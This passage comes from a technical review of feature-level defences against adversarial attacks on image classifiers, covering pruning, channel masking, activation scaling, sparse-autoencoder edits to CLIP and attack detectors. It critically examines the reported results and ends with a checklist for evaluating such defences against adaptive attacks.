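Masking the sensitive units raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 21 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Random masking didn't help, so the benefit came from the choice of units. The gain is far too large to be chance, since the sampling error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points.

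The 33.6% figure is only an upper bound on the masked network's robust accuracy. Increasing the attack from 10 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and going from 50 to 100 still lowered it by 6.1, so the attack hadn't converged. The unmasked network's accuracy was falling too. A longer attack might bring both networks' accuracy close to zero and remove most of the gap between them.

Xu and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget or whether they ran PGD against the masked network or the original one. The choice of network could change the conclusion. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 8 has to close a gap of 6 between the "lamp" and "sofa" logits. Each unit of perturbation raises the sofa logit by 1 through a sofa unit or by 0.8 through a wood unit. An attack on the original network uses the whole budget on the sofa unit and raises the logit by 8. Once the defender masks that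 unit, the same perturbation no longer raises the logit. But an attacker who knows about the mask can use the wood unit and raise the logit by 6.4, which is enough to close the gap.

The mask in this example raises the perturbation needed for the attack from 6 to 7.5. It would protect the image at a budget of 7 but not at 8. This effect is easy to measure properly because a fixed mask doesn't block gradients, so ordinary PGD can run directly on the masked network.

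Xu and colleagues suggest masking units whose concepts relate to the attacker's target label, but a defender doesn't know the target when an image arrives. A fixed list of units avoids the need to know it, but the list has to work for every target an attacker might pick.

### Learning which features to prune

Another approach is to remove vulnerable features during training, so that the rest of the network can adapt. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, define the vulnerability of a hidden feature $z_k$ as its average change under attack:

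$$v_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|z_k(x) - z_k(x')|\,\right]$$

During adversarial training, the network learns which features to mask, rather than simply deleting those with the highest values. One term in the mask's loss keeps the loss on attacked images low, and a second favours removing features. A separate penalty on the network's weights discourages vulnerability in the remaining features.

The table shows their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 0.03.

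| | Clean | Under PGD | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 49.9% | 0.050 |
| With the vulnerability penalty | 87.4% | 51.5% | 0.024 |
| With pruning | 88.4% | 55.6% | 0.022 |
| With both | 88.2% | 56.2% | 0.019 |

The full method removed about three-quarters of the units and still improved both accuracies. But lower vulnerability doesn't explain the gain in accuracy under attack well. The penalty and the pruning each cut average vulnerability by more than half, yet pruning added 5.8 points of accuracy under attack and the penalty only 1.7. An adversarially trained Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over each weight, reached 51.9% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the standard version, despite a vulnerability of 0.267.

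One reason is that the measure depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying the weights and constants of one ReLU layer by 0.1 and the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but reduces the first layer's measured vulnerability to a tenth. The measure also counts changes that don't affect later layers, so restoring features one at a time would better show which ones matter.

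The attack in these tests took the mask into account and had converged, since accuracy was 56.2% with both 100 and 1,000 steps. Accuracy also fell steadily as the budget grew, from 72.3% at 0.01 to 26.9% at 0.07. These results are encouraging, but they all come from PGD. With the ballot classifiers, several many-step attacks all gave 100% accuracy because the loss they shared was flawed. The gain of 6.3 points therefore needs to be confirmed using a margin loss and gradient-free attacks.

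### Choosing channels for each image

A pruned network uses the same features for every image. Later methods compute new channel weights for each image, so they can turn down a channel only when it is misleading. Bai and colleagues introduced one of these methods, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), in 2021, after observing that attacked images activate channels more evenly than clean ones. CAS adds a small auxiliary classifier to a hidden layer and rescales the channels by their importance.

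Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, object that Bai and colleagues never showed that CAS suppresses the channels it is meant to. To see which channels attacks still exploit after adversarial training, they first sorted the 512 channels in the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by their weight for the true class. About 150 channels near the bottom, which count against the true class, were much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. Adversarial training had reduced this extra activation but not eliminated it.

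Their method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), works in three steps. A small "probe" network makes a provisional prediction from the hidden layer. The method then measures each channel's relevance, which is how much the sum of the $k$ highest provisional logits would change if the channel became more active:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial a_i} \sum_{c \in \text{top } k} z_c$$

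Here $a_i$ is the activation of channel $i$. Finally, a function turns each relevance into a multiplier for the channel. A steep sigmoid gives a multiplier close to 0 for negative relevance and close to 1 for positive relevance. A softplus function also removes channels with negative relevance, but scales the others roughly in proportion to their relevance.

Yan and colleagues use at least two classes because the provisional prediction may already be wrong. If an attack has made "dog" the probe's first choice for an image of a cat, using only that class would keep the evidence for "dog" and remove the evidence for "cat", which would help the attacker. The top two classes are likely to include the true one. The next table shows the effect on four channels when the top two classes are cat and dog and the steepness is 10.

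| Channel | Effect on cat logit | Effect on dog logit | Relevance | Sigmoid multiplier | Softplus multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Whiskers | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Snout | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Wheels | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mask removes the wheels, which support neither class, and keeps the fur, which supports both. But it treats the whiskers and snout alike, although these channels distinguish cat from dog. CIFS should therefore work best against perturbations that activate features that support neither leading class. It helps less against attacks that promote a similar class, which are often the easiest. Relevance also depends on raw logits, so adding the same function of the image to every logit could change the mask without changing the probe's prediction.

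Yan and colleagues report that CIFS raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4 points under PGD with 100 steps.

### Recalibrating features instead of discarding them

Kim and colleagues argued in 2023 that discarding non-robust features wastes information that may still help with the prediction. Their method, feature separation and recalibration (FSR), splits a layer's features into robust and non-robust parts and passes the non-robust part through extra layers trained to recover the useful signal.

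Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, keep the idea of adjusting features but replace the extra layers with a simple scaling rule, called A3. A small learned layer marks some channels. If $s_1$ is the total activation of all channels and $s_2$ is the total of the marked ones, the rule computes

$$f = \frac{\ln(1 + s_2)}{\ln(1 + s_1)}$$

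and multiplies marked channels by $1 - f$ and the others by $f$. With $s_1 = 1{,}000$ and $s_2 = 100$, $f$ is 0.67, so marked channels keep 33% of their activation and the others keep 67%. If the marked channels hold half of the total activation, the figures are 10% and 90%.

During training, the network also runs with the scaling reversed, which enlarges activations instead of reducing them. Two extra loss terms encourage the reduced version to predict better than the enlarged one and to give similar logits for clean and attacked images. Only the reduced version makes predictions after training.

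### What happened under stronger attacks

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained the earlier methods with their official code and tested them all the same way. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All five networks were adversarially trained. The margin-loss column gives results under a 30-step attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss.

| | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss | AutoAttack |
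|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 47.5% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 82.5% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 43.4% |
| With CIFS | 80.6% | 49.5% | 49.1% | 43.7% |
| With FSR | 82.8% | 50.1% | 49.2% | 45.9% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

Every method appears to help under PGD, but under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS do slightly worse than adversarial training alone. Gonçalves and colleagues tested 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method, and both CAS and CIFS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18. FSR raised it in 14 and lowered it in 4, with changes between −1.8 and +1.6 points. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and gives no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences are weak evidence, though the consistent loss for CAS and CIFS is harder to dismiss.

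A3 improved accuracy under AutoAttack in every combination. Its gain over adversarial training is 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so PGD results greatly overstate its benefit. A further test, in which Gonçalves and colleagues turned off the scaling when the A3-trained network made predictions, suggests why.

| | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with A3, scaling off | 48.9% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
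| Trained with A3, scaling on | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

Turning the scaling on adds 8.1 points under PGD, which uses cross-entropy, but only 0.7 under the margin loss and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of A3's real gain must therefore come from how the extra losses trained the rest of the network. The scaling itself mainly seems to make cross-entropy attacks less effective.

One possible reason is that A3 acts just before the last layer in ResNet-18, so reducing the activations also reduces the logits. Halving all the logits would have the same effect as a softmax temperature of 2. An untargeted cross-entropy attack would then spread its promotion over more wrong classes, but a margin loss would still promote the same rival. Multiplying the logits back up before computing the attack's loss would test this explanation.

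AutoAttack uses the same set of attacks for every defence, so these results are upper bounds too. An adaptive attack on CIFS would also try to mislead the probe network, because a wrong provisional ranking makes the mask keep the wrong channels. An adaptive attack on A3 would have to deal with the marking step, which is almost all-or-nothing and uses random noise during training.

### How much this adds to adversarial training

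All the methods since Madaan and colleagues' pruning include adversarial training and add to it. This raises the question of whether adding a module helps more than improving the training or enlarging the network. The next table, again from Gonçalves and colleagues, gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that uses both clean and attacked images and balances accuracy on the two. WideResNet-34-10 is a larger network.

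| | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, TRADES | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 44.3% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| FSR | 45.9% | 47.5% | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| A3 | 47.3% | 49.3% | 51.6% | 51.4% |

Switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES helps ResNet-18 more than adding FSR does. Using the larger network helps more than adding A3, but it takes about 12 times as much computation per image. A3 adds less than 1%, which makes it attractive where computation is limited. These are ordinary networks of moderate size, so their accuracies are baselines for judging a module, not benchmark records. The best of them still misclassifies almost half of the images under attack.

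Average accuracy can also hide classes that remain easy to attack. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues examined, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 69.0% for cars but 16.7% for cats. A defence that mainly helps cars could raise the average while leaving the weakest class easy to attack.

### Sparse autoencoders as a defence for CLIP

With sparse autoencoders, a defender can choose more precisely what to remove, because each autoencoder feature is a direction across many units. Joseph and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to protect CLIP from typographic attacks, such as the word "tiger" written over a photograph of something else.

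They compared how active each feature was on ordinary images and on the same images with added text. They selected the features that were clearly more active with text, added any others that pointed in similar directions, and set the whole group to zero. The group contained 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer. The next table gives accuracy on three collections of images with misleading text. The alternative defence adds a learned token before each class name in CLIP's text input and leaves the image side unchanged.

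| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Learned token | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Text features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points. The gains ranged from 4 to 25 points, depending on the collection. Combining the two defences gave the best or joint-best result on every collection.

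These results don't show that the defence protects against small pixel perturbations. Typographic attacks all use visible text, so one list of text features can cover many of them. A pixel perturbation can promote "tiger" through stripes, fur or any other feature that raises its logit, and removing the text features would not prevent this. Testing the defence against such perturbations would require running PGD through the edited model, so that the attack could use the remaining features. The same method was also less effective when the misleading evidence was spread over the whole background. For photographs of water birds and land birds in front of unusual scenery, removing background features raised accuracy on the hardest group from 22.4% to 24.6%.

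Autoencoders can also control what a model learns during fine-tuning. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the original CLIP, then penalise the fine-tuned model for activating features that the same image did not activate in the original. The model can still change the strength of features that were already active. For example, it can learn to recognise a fire engine by giving more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint", which pickup trucks may also have.

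"Robust" in this paper means robust to changes in the kind of image, such as sketches in place of photographs. One of its test sets, ImageNet-A, contains unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult, known as "natural adversarial examples". Across four such sets, average accuracy was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.6% with the autoencoder penalty. A much simpler penalty on the squared change in the activations reached 64.5%, so nearly all of the benefit came from keeping the model close to the original. The autoencoder helped more on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, scoring 38.1 compared with 34.7 for the simpler penalty, though the autoencoder's score varied by about 1.6 between runs.

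The autoencoder isn't part of the final model, so it can't filter an attacked image. Applying the same penalty to attacked images during training would discourage the model from activating new features in response to perturbations, but it wouldn't prevent an attack from weakening features that support the true class.

### Detecting attacked images

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject attacked images. ML-LOO, a detector from 2019, removes one part of the image at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class changes. The changes might be 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 on a clean image, and 0.30, 0.02, 0.45 and 0.01 on an attacked one. The detector identifies attacked images by this much larger spread. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by promotion, since removing a part of the image that contains important evidence for the target class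 can greatly reduce that class's probability.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, use a similar idea. They slide a dark square over the image and measure how uncertain the classifier is at each position. The score is the average entropy over all $n$ positions:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( -\sum_c p_{i,c} \log_2 p_{i,c} \right)$$

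where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ when the square is at position $i$. If the classifier gives one class 99% and another 1% at every position, the score is 0.08, which is just below the default threshold of 0.1. If the probabilities become 50% each at one position in ten, the score rises to 0.17 and the detector flags the image.

Using a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, they tested the detector on sets containing equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a 7-by-7 square, the detector was right 96% of the time for JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels, and 90% of the time for DeepFool. For three attacks that take many gradient steps, the figures were 76% (PGD), 75% (APGD) and 62.5% (the basic iterative method).

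This pattern suggests that the detector mainly responds to small margins. DeepFool stops soon after it crosses a class boundary, so covering part of the image can easily change the prediction back. PGD continues after the label changes and usually produces a larger margin. An attacker could therefore partly evade the detector by running an ordinary attack for longer, without knowing how the detector works.

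The accuracies are also optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. Even then, their figures for PGD imply that the detector caught 75% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 23% of clean ones. If 100 images out of 10,000 were attacked, it would catch 75 of them and raise about 2,280 false alarms. They compare the detector's 76% accuracy with about 47% for adversarial training under PGD, but the tasks differ, because an adversarially trained classifier has to pick the correct class out of ten, while the detector only chooses between "clean" and "attacked".

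It may also be hard to combine this detector with a robust classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate, detection accuracy fell to 62% for PGD and 52% for the basic iterative method. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the weaker classifier's lower confidence on clean images. Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images, so it could cause the same problem.

*FeatureLens*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a detector that uses only the image, not the classifier. It computes 51 statistics from the image, such as the share of energy at high frequencies and the directions of local edges, and gives them to a small trained model. When the training and test images came from the same attack, the detector was right 97.8% to 99.85% of the time. When they came from different attacks, accuracy fell as low as 86.2%. Even then, an attacked image received a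 higher score than a clean one in 99.2% of random pairs. The statistics still separated attacked images from clean ones well, but the threshold learned from one attack was wrong for another.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable, but it shows only that a linear rule can separate one image from its own perturbed version, which is true of any two different points. A detector needs a single rule that works for all images. The experiments provide the evidence for such a rule, and they would be stronger with a control group of images carrying random noise of the same size as the perturbations, to test whether the detector responds to attacks or to any added noise.

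Neither study tested an attack designed to evade its detector. An attacker who knows about the detector would try to fool it and the classifier together. If $m(x')$ is the classifier's margin, $D(x')$ the detector's score and $\tau$ the threshold for flagging an image, the attack can minimise

$$m(x') + \lambda \max(0,\ D(x') - \tau)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. The sliding-square score has a gradient, so the attacker can use this loss directly. For the image statistics, the attacker could train a small neural network to imitate the detector and use its gradients. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and Wagner bypassed several earlier detectors with specially designed losses. The attack that preserved heat maps while changing the prediction also shows that an attacker can satisfy a second condition of this kind, so a detector based on attribution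 spread needs the same test.

### A checklist for judging a feature-level defence

1. Identify the threat. Misleading text, unfamiliar kinds of images and small perturbations need separate tests, and success against one is not evidence of success against another.

2. Attack the complete system. The gradients should pass through every mask, probe network and scaling step. Where a step blocks gradients, use a smooth approximation, and where it is random, average over many draws.

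3. Attack the part that chooses the features. For a probe network, add a term to the loss that pushes the true class out of its top predictions. For a fixed mask, check which unmasked units the new attack uses.

4. Turn the defence off without retraining, and attack the network again. Do this with both cross-entropy and a margin loss. If the defence helps under only one of them, it has probably weakened the attack more than it has strengthened the network.

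5. Replace the chosen features with random ones. Mask or rescale the same number, and repeat any training that followed the choice. The difference between the two results shows how much the choice of features contributed.

6. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then add restarts, other losses and attacks without gradients.

7. Compare the defence with adversarial training on the same network, data and budget. Include a better training method and a larger network in the comparison, along with the computation each one needs.

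8. Score promotion and suppression again with perturbations made for the defended network. If the old attack caused 4 points of promotion and 2 of suppression, and the new one causes 1 and 5, the defence has changed the route of the attack but not the loss in margin.

9. Report the cost for clean images and the results for each class. For a detector, this means giving the false-alarm rate at a threshold chosen in advance, and counting an attack as successful only if the image is both misclassified and not flagged.
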